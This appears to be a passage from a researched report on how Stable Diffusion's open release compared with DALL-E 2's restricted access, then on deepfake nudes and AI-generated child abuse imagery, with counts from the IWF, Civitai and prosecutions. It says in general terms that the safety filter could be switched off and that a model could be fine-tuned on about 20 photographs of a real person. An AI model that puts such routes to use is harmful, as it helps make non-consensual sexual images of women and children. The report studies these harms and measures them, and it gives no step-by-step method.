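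Whether this made Stable Diffusion an open equivalent of DALL-E 2 depends on how loosely "equivalent" is meant. The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000* judged that DALL-E 2 still performed better. Romero (2022), in *What You May Have Missed #3*, found it easier to get a good photorealistic result from DALL-E 2 with a simple prompt, and thought it much better at altering or extending existing pictures. These are reviewers' impressions, not measurements. Stable Diffusion could also depict prominent people, which OpenAI had deliberately prevented DALL-E 2 from doing. This made it a better tool than DALL-E 2 for faking pictures of real people, though it was slightly worse for harmless uses.

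### What the training cost

Mostaque said that training Stable Diffusion had taken about 150,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, using 256 of them at once, and put the market price at about $600,000. CompVis's model card lists the same number of hours and chips but no price. Both sets of figures come from the same project, so their agreement shows only that they are consistent. With 256 chips running, 150,000 chip-hours take about 24 days, which fits Stability AI's statement to researchers in August that it had trained the model over the previous month.

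That announcement also mentions a cluster of 4,000 A100s, but Stable Diffusion must have used only a small part of it. Running the whole cluster for a month would have taken nearly 2.9 million chip-hours.

The price is less certain than the amount of computing. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 328*, gives the original cost as around $300,000, also citing Mostaque on Twitter. For 150,000 hours, $600,000 works out to $4 an hour and $300,000 to $2. The higher rate may be a list price and the lower one closer to what a large customer paid, but that is a guess. Neither figure seems to include salaries, data collection or failed experiments, and The Decoder suspected that staff and data were the larger expenses.

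Many companies could have afforded even the higher figure. Mostaque guessed in July that DALL-E 2 had needed about a million A100 hours, which would cost $4 million at the same rate, but he was a competitor with no access to OpenAI's records. Training costs then kept falling. Clark reports that Mosaic, a company specializing in cheap training, trained a comparable model for $160,000 a few months after Stable Diffusion, and for under $50,000 by May 2023. At such prices, OpenAI could not have kept the capability scarce for long by withholding its own weights.

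### A licence and an adjustable filter

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion's weights under the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence. The licence allows commercial use but forbids using the model to break the law, generate false information, discriminate against individuals or give medical advice, among other things. Anyone who redistributes the model must include the licence, and anyone who builds a service on it must show the licence to its users. The text reproduced in Hugging Face's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) describes the aim as both open and responsible use.

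The standard software package also came with a safety filter that checked finished images and was on by default. Stability AI wrote that users could readily adjust the filter's settings, and ActuIA, a French AI news site, reported that they could disable it. CDM, a site about music and art technology, said the filter was probably essential but expected artists to bypass it.

Neither the licence nor the filter does much about a person running the model at home. To enforce the licence, somebody has to notice a breach, find out who committed it and take that person to court. On a home computer, no company sees the prompt or keeps a record of it, there is no account to close, and the picture may never leave the machine. The filter is a separate program on the same computer, and the owner can choose not to run it. The licence has more force against a business that offers the model to the public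 under its own name, because the business is easier to identify and sue.

Stable Diffusion's content restrictions depended on who hosted it. The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022) reported on 21 August that DreamStudio, Stability AI's own website for the model, blocked sexual and violent prompts, but that the version people could run themselves would have no such restrictions.

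Stable Diffusion's training data also lacked the safeguard OpenAI had added by removing explicit pictures. Stability AI and LAION chose the main training images with a program that predicted how beautiful people would find them, using ratings from early testers. Such a filter improves the average picture but does not particularly tend to remove nudity.

### The case for openness

Mostaque acknowledged that people would abuse the model. "A percentage of people are simply unpleasant and weird, but that's humanity," he said in August. He expected the technology to become widespread in any case, and called it paternalistic and condescending of AI specialists not to trust society with it. He argued that with hundreds of thousands of people building on the model, countermeasures would also emerge, and the net benefit would be immense.

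His forecast was well founded, because the design and the data were public and plenty of companies could have paid for the training. It is weaker as a defence of the release, because Stability AI was the company making the technology widespread, and a later release would have left more time to prepare. His trust in society also overlooks the fact that one person with the weights can make any number of abusive images, and the good behaviour of most other users doesn't help the people in them.

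Others cared more about who would control the technology. *Text-to-Image Generation and the Path to Truly Open AI* argues that Stable Diffusion's release came closer to "open AI" than anything OpenAI had done with DALL-E, and praises image generators for letting people with ideas but little drawing skill make art. Romero saw another benefit in the pressure open models put on companies that favour secrecy in the name of safety. Mostaque stressed that only Stability AI's 75 employees had voting rights in the company, not billionaires, big funds or governments.

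Openness also suited Stability AI commercially. About two months after the release, an interviewee from the company told Innovation Origins that the launch had attracted great interest from investors. Stability AI, like OpenAI, therefore had money at stake in the debate, though this does not make its arguments wrong.

The same interviewee argued that outsiders could now evaluate the model in public, whereas with a closed company they would have neither the control nor the expertise to do so. This part of the case has the best early evidence. By 30 August, eight days after the release, Willison and Andy Baio had examined 12 million of Stable Diffusion's training images, about half a percent of the 2.3 billion in the English collection. Nobody outside OpenAI could do the same for DALL-E 2. However, they relied on LAION's publication of the data, and a developer could publish its data while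 keeping its weights private.

Access to the weights let outsiders build things faster than any single company was likely to. In the first week, Willison found people turning crude sketches into detailed pictures, working on a plug-in for Photoshop, and converting a clip from Disney's *Aladdin* into rough 3D animation frame by frame. He was enthusiastic about all of this but uneasy that the model had been trained on artists' pictures without their consent, and he thought it could threaten their livelihoods.

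### OpenAI allows faces and drops the list

Four weeks after Stable Diffusion's release, on Monday 19 September, OpenAI told users they could upload and edit pictures of real faces again. According to Gizmodo, the company said it had built new detection and response techniques to prevent misuse. It still barred users from uploading pictures of people without their consent, or pictures they had no rights to. OpenAI described the demand as mostly domestic and professional, coming from people who wanted to try hairstyles on themselves or tidy the background of family photos, and from a reconstructive surgeon who had been using DALL-E to help patients visualize results. The consent rule must have relied largely on trust, since OpenAI could not tell from a photograph whether the person in it had agreed.

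OpenAI removed the waiting list for DALL-E 2 on 28 September. The model had more than 1.5 million active users making over 2 million images a day, or little more than one each. In August, Stable Diffusion's 10,000 testers had made nearly as many a day. The comparison suggests how much a small group can produce without usage limits, but it does not establish which model people preferred, because heavy users are more likely to join an early test.

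The table gives the main changes in access, counting from the day OpenAI announced DALL-E 2.

| Date in 2022 | Day | Model | Who could use it | Form of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | 0 | DALL-E 2 | Up to 400 selected people | Restricted preview |
| 18 May | 42 | DALL-E 2 | Up to 1,000 more people a week | Restricted preview |
| 11 July | 96 | Midjourney | Anyone, for 24 hours | Hosted |
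| 13 July | 98 | Midjourney | Anyone, though perhaps still with a wait | Hosted |
| 20 July | 105 | DALL-E 2 | A million people from the waiting list, over some weeks | Hosted, paid after free credits |
| 26 July | 111 | Midjourney | Anyone, without an invitation | Hosted |
| 10 August | 126 | Stable Diffusion | Researchers who applied | Weights, on request |
| 17 August | 133 | Stable Diffusion | Anyone who found the leaked copy | Weights, without permission |
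| 21 August | 137 | Stable Diffusion | Anyone, through DreamStudio | Hosted, with prompt restrictions |
| 22 August | 138 | Stable Diffusion | Anyone | Open release |
| 19 September | 166 | DALL-E 2 | Existing users, now with uploads of real faces | Hosted |
| 28 September | 175 | DALL-E 2 | Anyone who signed up | Hosted |

The public could thus download Stable Diffusion 138 days after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, and OpenAI ended its waiting list 37 days after that. (OpenAI's own timeline puts the paid beta in June, but its announcement bears the date 20 July.)

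OpenAI's demonstration may have provoked its rivals, and the rivals may then have forced OpenAI to open up. The order of events in the table is consistent with both claims but proves neither, and the evidence for each is quite different.

### Did DALL-E 2 speed up its rivals?

Stability AI acknowledged "insights" from DALL-E 2 but did not specify them. DALL-E 2 first converts the prompt into CLIP's numerical description of a matching image, then draws a picture from that description. Stable Diffusion, by contrast, skips this intermediate step and feeds the encoded prompt straight into the denoising network. The borrowing identified in its model card came from Google's Imagen.

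Most of the technical groundwork predated the launch, including latent diffusion and the LAION dataset that Stability AI had supported. The Algorithmic Bridge's *An OpenAI Story* traces the AI art scene to independent developers' experiments with CLIP, and credits OpenAI with a key role for releasing CLIP and for showing in April what DALL-E 2 could do.

Dayma had already released DALL-E mini when OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, though press accounts sometimes reversed this order. NPR (2022) reported that excitement over the invitation-only DALL-E had inspired Dayma's model. That excitement may well explain why so many people used it that summer. Freethink's *Text-to-image AIs are changing art forever* recommended the model, under its new name Craiyon, to readers who were stuck on the waiting list or did not want to join.

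That suggests DALL-E 2 more plausibly helped its rivals by creating demand that OpenAI did not meet. OpenAI showed millions of people pictures they could not make themselves, but for more than three months it let only a small number of them try. A company with a good model and no waiting list therefore had a ready audience and little need to advertise.

Stability AI carried out the final training run in roughly the month before 10 August. The run therefore began about three months after OpenAI launched DALL-E 2, long enough for the reaction to that launch to affect how much Stability AI spent and how fast it moved. On 13 July, Mostaque publicly estimated what it would take to train DALL-E 2 from scratch. But the project must have been under way before the final run, because early testers of Stable Diffusion had supplied the ratings used to choose its training images.

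DALL-E 2 therefore probably added urgency and demand to a project that did not depend on it. Without the launch, somebody would very likely still have trained a large latent diffusion model on LAION's data, perhaps some months later. The length of any delay can't be estimated, since no comparable case without DALL-E 2 exists. The effect on Midjourney is even harder to judge, because the company disclosed so little about how it built its model.

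### Did the rivals speed up OpenAI?

Miles Brundage's remark to Vox that some researchers saw others "catching up" is the only statement from inside OpenAI that bears directly on the role of competition. It is good evidence that some people at OpenAI felt competition by April, when he made it. But he was talking about the restricted preview and describing some of the staff, not a management decision, so the remark cannot explain steps the company took three and five months later. It also weakens the claim that DALL-E 2 prompted its rivals to act, since those researchers saw others catching up before the launch.

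Stable Diffusion's release cannot have caused OpenAI's July beta, which came 33 days earlier. Midjourney opened about a week before OpenAI did, and if that had any effect, it was probably on the choice of day. By then OpenAI had already been asking its testers about prices, and it had said in April that it planned to offer DALL-E 2 more widely in time. A week is also very short for setting up payments and preparing to admit a million people.

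The July decision was also the largest expansion of access that year. At 1,000 people a week, OpenAI would have admitted about 9,000 between 18 May and 20 July. It then promised a million invitations, and by 19 September it had more than a million users, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's image generator DALL-E can now edit human faces*. OpenAI ended the waiting list on 28 September, completing a process it had announced before anybody could download Stable Diffusion.

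OpenAI attributed that last step to safety. It wrote that experience with real users had improved its systems, "making wider availability possible today". It said that its filters had become better at rejecting sexual and violent requests, and that it had new ways of detecting misuse. There is no reason to doubt these improvements, as OpenAI had been adjusting the filters since the spring. But the announcement gave no figures for them, so outsiders could not judge whether the system had become safe enough only in late September or earlier. Safety improvements could also have made wider access possible without being the reason OpenAI opened it that week.

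Commentators at the time saw competition as a reason for OpenAI's loosening of restrictions on DALL-E. Romero thought that competition from Midjourney and Stability AI was "most likely a critical factor" in ending the waiting list, and said that most of his readers who lacked access to DALL-E were already using one of the others. Verdict linked the return of face uploads to growing competition from services with fewer restrictions. Neither cited anyone at OpenAI, and both based their inferences on the dates and the state of the market.

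The state of the market supports the view that competition led OpenAI to end its waiting list. Stable Diffusion had 10 million users by October, according to Platformer's *How to see the future using DALL-E 3*, although it is unclear how anyone could count the users of a model that runs on private computers. OpenAI was making people wait for something they could get elsewhere immediately, which is hard to justify commercially. However, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) reported that prices stayed the same when the list ended on 28 September. If OpenAI had mainly been worried about losing customers, it might have cut prices, since its users had complained about the cost in July and threatened to leave for Midjourney.

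OpenAI had probably decided to open DALL-E 2 before Stable Diffusion came out, and competition probably brought the end of the waiting list forward, perhaps by weeks. The evidence for competitive pressure is somewhat stronger on face uploads. OpenAI was still defending its ban on them in July, but lifted it 28 days after Stable Diffusion's release let people edit anybody's face without asking OpenAI. By then the ban was preventing less harm than before, while still annoying customers. Even so, OpenAI did not copy its rivals' rules, and DALL-E 2 still would not produce a realistic picture of President Biden when the waiting list ended.

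## Sexual images of real people and of children, 2022 to 2026

People were using a leaked copy of Stable Diffusion to make fake nudes of celebrities before the model's official release in August 2022. Reddit soon banned several forums where people shared sexual images made with the model, but users could still make more because they already had the weights on their own computers.

Nobody knows how many of these images exist, because Stability AI has no record of what people generate at home, whereas OpenAI could count the images people made with DALL-E 2. Researchers have instead counted what they can observe, such as altered models offered for download, visits to websites, images that analysts find online, and complaints from victims. Any of these counts can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the number of people harmed.

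### From celebrities to classmates

Stable Diffusion could draw many famous people because it was trained on captioned pictures from the web, where their names and faces often appear together. Its training data included few or no captioned photographs of a typical pupil or office worker, so a prompt with that person's name would produce a picture of someone else.

From September 2022, fine-tuning removed this limit, because a few photographs could supply the missing face. Kamachee and colleagues write that early misuse of Stable Diffusion for NCII focused largely on celebrities. With fine-tuning, people could use photographs from a social media account or a school yearbook, so anybody with a small presence online became a possible target.

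Fine-tuning took some skill at first. Other people then built simple interfaces and ready-made "nudify" apps on top of the open models, so users didn't need to know how the models worked. Kamachee and colleagues count dozens of these apps. They also cite ActiveFence, a company that monitors online abuse, which reported that online threads about making NCII of private individuals rose 400% between 2022 and 2023. The figure is for threads, not images or victims, and Kamachee and colleagues do not give the starting number.

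*Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that finds child abuse images online and has them removed, describes several cases among young people. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of nudify apps, and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or shared the pictures. A pupil at a Romanian high school made fake nudes of 11 classmates. In South Korea in 2024, networks on the messaging app Telegram spread thousands of sexual deepfakes of people from more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions. Teenagers and people in their twenties made up 92% of the victims, and more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers.

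These cases show that the targets had changed, but not which software the offenders used. Nudify tools existed before Stable Diffusion, and some apps may have used older methods.

### Altered models of identifiable people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), the most detailed study of the supply of deepfake tools, examined model variants rather than pictures. The researchers read the variants' names, tags, descriptions and download counts on two model-sharing websites, Civitai, which specializes in image generation, and Hugging Face, which hosts models of all kinds. They did not generate any images, for ethical reasons.

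They first collected the 34,439 variants on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". Users downloaded these 14,908,183 times between the site's launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024. Most were made to produce photorealistic pictures of one named person, and about 80% were small add-on files called LoRAs.

The download figure does not show how many people downloaded variants or how many images they made, because one person may have downloaded dozens of variants, and one variant can produce any number of images, including harmless ones. Each variant was downloaded about 430 times on average. The 100 most popular account for about 1.4 million downloads, just under a tenth of the total, so demand was spread across thousands of depicted people, not just a few stars.

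Of those top 100, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man, and two depicted mixed groups. Film and television accounted for 46 of them, music for 25, adult entertainment for 14 and internet fame for 13. Further down the list, the label "Celebrity" covered people who were not widely known. Uploaders had tagged 1,165 variants with Instagram, 504 with YouTube, 317 with Twitch and 287 with TikTok, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

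The method probably missed most model variants made to depict entirely private people. Somebody who fine-tunes a model on a classmate has little reason to publish it, let alone under that tag, and Hawkins and colleagues could not see what people shared in private groups. Their count is therefore best read as a minimum for publicly offered variants depicting people with at least some public profile.

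Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded a "Celebrity" variant. Half of them had uploaded just one, and a single account had uploaded 975. Tips for all the variants together came to about $1,500, so money does not seem to have been the main motive, at least on the site itself.

The number meant for sexual images is harder to establish. Uploaders had tagged 4,998 variants, or 14.5%, as "sexy", but only 77 as "nude" and 46 as "nsfw" (not safe for work). The "sexy" tag is weak evidence that a variant was meant for making nudes, but uploaders had a reason to hide that purpose, because Civitai forbade sexual or suggestive pictures of real people. Some hinted at it anyway, and a few stated openly in their descriptions that the variant tended to produce nudity. The tags support the researchers' statement that many uploaders signalled such a purpose, but they do not show that most did.

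Hawkins and colleagues looked more closely at 15,349 variants with Stable Diffusion or Flux in the name. Flux is an open model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. The researchers left out variants with few downloads and used each variant's name and description to judge whether it depicted an identifiable person.

| Variants examined | On Hugging Face | Of identifiable people | On Civitai | Of identifiable people |
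|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 3,872 | 11 (0.3%) | 7,119 | 799 (11%) |
| Flux | 1,286 | 186 (14%) | 3,072 | 1,085 (35%) |

Women were the subjects of 2,006 of these 2,081 deepfake variants, or 96%. (The paper's totals are two higher, apparently because of an addition error.) On Civitai, the variants depicting women drew 98% of the downloads. The researchers inferred gender from names, which could cause a few mistakes but hardly a disparity this large. Many of these variants must also be in the "Celebrity" count, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

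Only 257 of the deepfake variants also had names that suggested sexual content, usually because the person depicted worked in adult films. Most variants with sexual names did not depict anyone identifiable. Pornographic and deepfake variants were thus largely separate as listed, but users could combine the two on their own computers.

The first "Celebrity" variant appeared on Civitai in November 2022, and in December 2024 alone users uploaded almost 2,400. Uploads rose sharply in August 2024, which Hawkins and colleagues connect with the release of Flux that month. Flux made better pictures and was easy to fine-tune. Some uploaders reported using as few as 20 photographs, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on consumer hardware. By December 2024, 44% of new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted identifiable people. The timing fits the researchers' explanation well, although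 growth in Civitai's audience may also have contributed to the rise.

As far as anyone can tell, nearly all of this activity went against the wishes of the people depicted. Hawkins and colleagues found no sign of consent in the model descriptions on Hugging Face, although the site's rules required it. Civitai's rules covered the pictures on its pages but did not clearly forbid variants of people who had not consented. Civitai enforced its ban on photorealistic depictions of minors much more strictly, and the researchers found no variant designed to produce them.

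### Visitors to nudify services, and what teenagers report

Graphika, a company that studies online networks, measured demand from another side. In September 2023, 34 providers of synthetic NCII received more than 24 million unique visitors to their websites, according to figures that Kamachee and colleagues take from its report. Spam containing links to such services had increased by more than 2,000% since the start of that year. Graphika also found 52 Telegram groups that gave access to them, with at least a million users in total. (Kamachee and colleagues date the Telegram figure to September 2024, but the Graphika report they cite is from 2023, so the year is probably a slip.)

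The visitor figure shows that these services had a mass audience within about a year of Stable Diffusion's release, but not how many visitors made a picture. Some will have come out of curiosity, and a person who visited several of the sites could be counted more than once. The figure also covers only one month, so it cannot be used to measure how much the audience had grown.

Surveys come closer to counting victims. The children's agency UNICEF, the charity network ECPAT and the police organization INTERPOL carried out a study in 11 countries. According to IWF, the study found that at least 1.2 million children said somebody had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. The figure must be an estimate scaled up from a sample, because no survey interviews that many victims. In some of the countries, the rate was one child in 25, or about one in a typical classroom.

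This is probably the best available measure of how common the abuse is among children, because it is based on a question about the child's own images and covers a fixed period. It can still be too low if children don't know that fakes of them exist, or too high if they believe threats from people who never made any.

Other surveys with broader questions produce higher percentages. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of somebody associated with their school. Hundreds of students can hear about the same picture, so this is not the percentage who were victims. They also cite a British survey in which 13% of teenagers had "experienced" a sexual deepfake, which could mean either seeing one or appearing in one.

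### Counting AI-generated images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has the longest series of counts of AI-generated CSAM. It began monitoring AI images in early 2023. It is one of the few hotlines in the world legally allowed to search for abuse images as well as respond to public tips.

Its first study, published in October 2023, covered one forum on the dark web (sites that ordinary browsers cannot reach) over one month. Users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there. Analysts selected the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged 2,978 of them illegal in the UK. Of these, 2,562 were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs, and the rest were drawings or other clearly artificial pictures.

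The later annual figures come from the hotline's routine work across the internet. According to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, analysts assessed 15,036 AI-generated images and videos as child sexual abuse in 2024 and 2025 combined. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports 4,586 still images for 2025. Subtracting those images and all the videos from the total leaves about 7,000 still images for 2024.

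| Period | What the IWF counted | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of 2023 | Illegal AI images on one forum, realistic or not | 2,978 | Not covered |
| 2024 | Realistic AI material found in all its work | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | The same | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | The same, still images only | 6,310 | Not covered |

The first row is not comparable with the others. In 2023 the IWF intensively examined one forum, which it chose because people were posting AI images there. The later figures depend on what the public reported and where analysts happened to search. The forum alone yielded 2,562 realistic images in a month, whereas the IWF recorded an average of about 380 a month from all sources in 2025. Treating these figures as one trend would imply an implausible 85% fall in the amount of such material over those two years.

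Even between comparable years, the trend depends on what is counted. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The number of still images fell by about a third, but the increase in videos more than made up the difference. The number of reports containing realistic AI material rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, outpacing the number of images and videos because each report contained fewer items on average.

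In January 2026, IWF's *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* (2026) reported that the number of videos had risen 26,362%, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025. By March the IWF had found three more, which brought the rise to 26,385%. Because the 2024 count was only 13, each extra video adds almost eight percentage points. The percentage is correct, but the count of 3,443 describes the problem better.

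The IWF first saw AI-generated abuse videos in early 2024, when most were crude. The Japan Times reported that its analysts found 1,286 in the first half of 2025, compared with two in the same months of 2024. That leaves more than 2,000 for the second half of 2025. The IWF says the spread of open video models that year may be one reason for the increase. Its analysts also have the impression that some offenders moved from still images to video, which would also help explain the fall in still images, but the IWF does not record such shifts.

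Still images then increased again. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports IWF figures from October 2026 showing 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of the year, against 4,512 in all of 2025. (The IWF had earlier given 4,586 for 2025, a negligible difference.) Because 2025 was a low year for still images, this comparison somewhat overstates the longer-run increase. But analysts were finding about 1,050 images a month, nearly twice the 2024 rate, so the increase does not depend on using 2025 as the baseline.

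In 2025, AI images made up only 1% of the 449,298 still images that the IWF recorded as child sexual abuse. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI images, and the most common age group was 7 to 10. The most severe category under UK law, which includes rape and sexual torture, accounted for 65% of the AI videos, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

Better image quality makes the count less reliable. *Harm without limits* explains that IWF analysts record an item as AI-generated only if its source or the file's metadata indicates this. They count any other AI image as a photograph. Early AI images often had a glossy look that gave them away, but by 2025 some were grainy and badly lit, like amateur snapshots. The true number is therefore probably higher than the published one, and the gap may be growing.

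The IWF also sees only part of what exists, since offenders can keep images on their own machines or exchange them over encrypted services. It counted 202 model variants on offer on one dark-web forum in December 2025, including some trained to reproduce the faces of known abuse victims, child actors and other children in the public eye. Strict moderation may have kept such variants off Civitai, but some people shared them elsewhere.

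### Children's own reports

Children in the UK can ask for the removal of sexual images of themselves through Report Remove, a service that the IWF runs with the helpline Childline. Since 2025 they have been able to say they think an image is fake. The IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026) records 397 reports of suspected fakes in 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026. Analysts confirmed that the images met the legal definition of child sexual abuse in 221 of the reports from 2025 and 268 of those from 2026.

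These numbers have an advantage over the others because each report comes from a child who knows about the image and wants it removed. But the child decides whether the image counts as "fake", which covers any digital manipulation, including ordinary photo editing. When analysts accept a report, they confirm that the image is illegal, not that AI was used to make it.

Some of the increase may also come from wider use of the service. The IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove* found that fakes featured in 21% of all reports in 2025, which implies a total of about 1,900 reports. In October 2026 the IWF announced that reports of sexual extortion in the first half of the year had already passed the total for 2025, so other kinds of report were rising too. Without the overall number for 2026, it is impossible to tell whether fakes are taking up a larger share. There is also no earlier year to compare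 with, because the question was new in 2025.

### Reports to the American clearinghouse

In the United States, online companies must report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports on to the police. Kamachee and colleagues cite the center's count of reports involving generative AI, which rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. The category includes nudify apps and texts such as guides to grooming children, as well as AI-made pictures.

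In 2025 the total passed a million, but the increase is a poor measure of what people made with image generators. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the year's reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images while scanning data it had collected to train AI models. The images were already in circulation and had not been made with AI, but the clearinghouse counted them as AI-related because Amazon found them in training data.

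A company that checks its training data carefully can thus raise the national total more than thousands of offenders do, and one that doesn't check adds nothing to it. The 2025 total is not comparable with earlier totals as a measure of AI-generated CSAM. The rise from 2023 to 2024 is more suggestive of a real increase, but some of it could be because more AI companies began reporting and those already reporting looked more closely.

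### A prosecution that names Stable Diffusion

Few public records link a specific model to a specific offender, but the US case against Steven Anderegg does. The Justice Department announced the Wisconsin man's arrest in May 2024. According to court papers, he used Stable Diffusion to make thousands of realistic sexual images of young children and sent some of them to a 15-year-old boy on Instagram. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending obscene material to a child.

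Instagram exposed the case by reporting his account to the clearinghouse. Nobody had noticed him generating the images, as one would expect when a model runs on a private computer. If he had never sent the pictures to anyone, the police might not have found them. Prosecutions therefore provide little information about offenders who neither share their images nor contact children.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed the possession charge, ruling that the Constitution protects the private possession of obscene material at home, but let the other charges stand. The government appealed. According to the IWF's summary, the ruling may protect purely private possession of AI-generated CSAM but not its production.

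In the same month, Europol, the EU's police agency, supported an operation in 19 countries against a network that distributed fully AI-generated abuse images. Police identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 people. Europol said the lack of national laws on such images had made the investigation exceptionally difficult.

### Effects on the people depicted

Much of the evidence on harm to victims comes from people whose real abuse was photographed. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which the IWF cites, nearly 70% of survivors said they constantly feared that somebody who had seen the images would recognize them. It had already happened to 30%. Two-thirds said the endless circulation of the images was a central source of their trauma.

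The survey predates modern image generators, and all its respondents had also suffered physical abuse, so it cannot show how badly a fake alone affects someone. But some of the harm it describes should also apply to fakes. The fear of being recognized depends on what viewers see and believe, and a stranger or future employer may be unable to tell that a convincing picture is fake. The person depicted also has as little control over where a fake spreads as over where a real picture does.

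AI can generate new images of survivors whose abuse was photographed. One survivor, whom the IWF calls Olivia, was abused between the ages of three and eight and is now in her twenties. Offenders have trained model variants on the pictures of her abuse and offered the models free of charge. Another survivor, whom The Guardian called Megan in a 2024 article, said the possibility of such manipulation made abuse from more than a decade earlier feel as if it were still going on. She also feared that altered images could give the false impression that she had not been harmed. These individual accounts do not show how common such reactions are, but they describe harm that counts of images do not measure.

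The IWF gives the former child actor Mara Wilson as an example of a victim of AI-generated CSAM, but the headline of the article it cites suggests that the images of her were made by older means. It says that her picture was used in child abuse images and that AI is now putting others through the same experience. Even if so, her account is relevant because it shows that a fake can distress the person in it for years, however it was made.

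The effects also reach young people who have never been targeted. In a 2024 survey by the British organization Girlguiding, 59% of girls and young women aged 11 to 21 worried that somebody might use AI to impersonate them or make fake images of them. The question measured worry rather than actual abuse, and it was not limited to sexual images. Worry this widespread may influence what girls are willing to post or how they behave online.

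Extortion is another danger. Offenders have long demanded money from children by threatening to publish nude pictures of them, but they first had to obtain the pictures. With a nudify app, they can make one from an ordinary photograph. The IWF still described this mainly as a worry in its 2025 data, and it does not publish a count of extortion cases that involved AI fakes.

Some people have argued that fully synthetic images could do good by giving offenders a substitute for real ones. The IWF replies that no evidence supports this and that viewing such material may increase the risk of contact with children. It relies partly on a Finnish charity's 2021 survey of 5,171 people who used CSAM on the dark web. Of these, 44% said that viewing it had made them think about seeking contact with a child, and 37% said they had sought it. But the respondents chose to take part, the survey concerned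 CSAM in general, and people who already wanted contact may also view the most. The survey gives reason to doubt the substitution argument, but it does not prove that AI images cause further abuse.

AI images can also harm children who do not appear in them. Police examine abuse pictures partly to find and rescue victims, and a realistic fake may lead them to search for a child who does not exist and delay the rescue of real ones. Investigators may also dismiss a genuine photograph as synthetic.

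## Attempts to restrain the models after release, 2022 to 2026

One month after Stable Diffusion's public release, Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress from California, asked the US government to act against it. She made the appeal on 22 September 2022, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022). Her letter, which Vote Smart reproduces, went to the national security adviser and the head of the White House science office. She urged them to use any powers they had, including export controls, against "unsafe releases", and to tell her what further powers they might need.

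Eshoo cited pictures of violently beaten Asian women from online chat rooms, and 4chan threads of pornography, some of it showing real people. She also quoted Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, advising users who wanted sexual or offensive pictures to "make it on your own GPUs [graphics chips] when the model is released". She concluded that the company knew or should have known what would happen.

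She exaggerated when she wrote that Stability AI had taken no discernible steps against misuse, since she then described the licence and the safety filter. But she was right that users could easily get around the filter. She also thought people were probably already making sexual images of real children, though she acknowledged that nobody could know how many, and later cases and counts supported her view.

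Export controls were poorly suited to the purpose. They restrict what leaves a country, and Stable Diffusion came largely from a university in Munich and a company based in London. By the time Eshoo wrote, its weights were already on computers around the world. A control could at most have discouraged later American releases.

Eshoo wrote to the same two offices on 18 October about AI and biological weapons, citing Stable Diffusion as an example of the harm releases without safeguards can do, DataGuidance reported. Neither letter led the government to restrict the model.

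### Version 1.5 and the least cautious partner

The first letter may have had more effect on Stability AI. By October the company was holding back the next version of the model, 1.5, and said it wanted to do more work on safety first. Its partner Runway also had the weights and published them on Hugging Face that month.

Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take the model down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. A Hugging Face employee announced the request in a public thread (julien-c, in *Legal issue(s)*). Runway's chief executive replied there that nobody had breached anything. He pointed out that Runway's Patrick Esser had co-developed the model and that it carried an open licence, and he thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. Stability AI then withdrew its request.

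One commenter pointed out that the licence on the earlier versions was irrevocable and let anyone distribute altered copies, and that version 1.5 was such a copy. That would have made a lawsuit difficult. But the licence did not require anyone to publish a new version, so Stability AI could have withheld 1.5 if it had been the only one with the weights.

Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that $n$ organizations each hold the weights, and that each independently has a probability $p$ of deciding to publish them. The probability that at least one does so is

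$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 20%, the probability that at least one holder publishes is 20% with a single holder, 49% with three and 67% with five, although each holder is equally cautious. Stable Diffusion's partners did not decide independently, so the formula is only a rough guide here. But the partner who wanted to publish needed nobody's agreement, so those who wanted to wait had to persuade everyone. A decision to wait could also be challenged every day until the model was published, and publication was final.

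The release of version 1.5 did little immediate damage to safety, because version 1.4 was already public and could do much the same things, but it mattered more over time. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a history of version 1.5 by the American child-protection charity Thorn, describes it as still the most popular base model among people dedicated to abusing children.

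Stability AI later wrote that it had taken over exclusive development of Stable Diffusion in late 2022, starting with version 2.0. This prevented a partner from overruling it again. It also let the company distance itself from version 1.5, which it had once claimed as its property. In 2024 a spokesperson stressed that Stability AI had neither released nor maintained that version.

### Version 2.0 and the removal of sexual images

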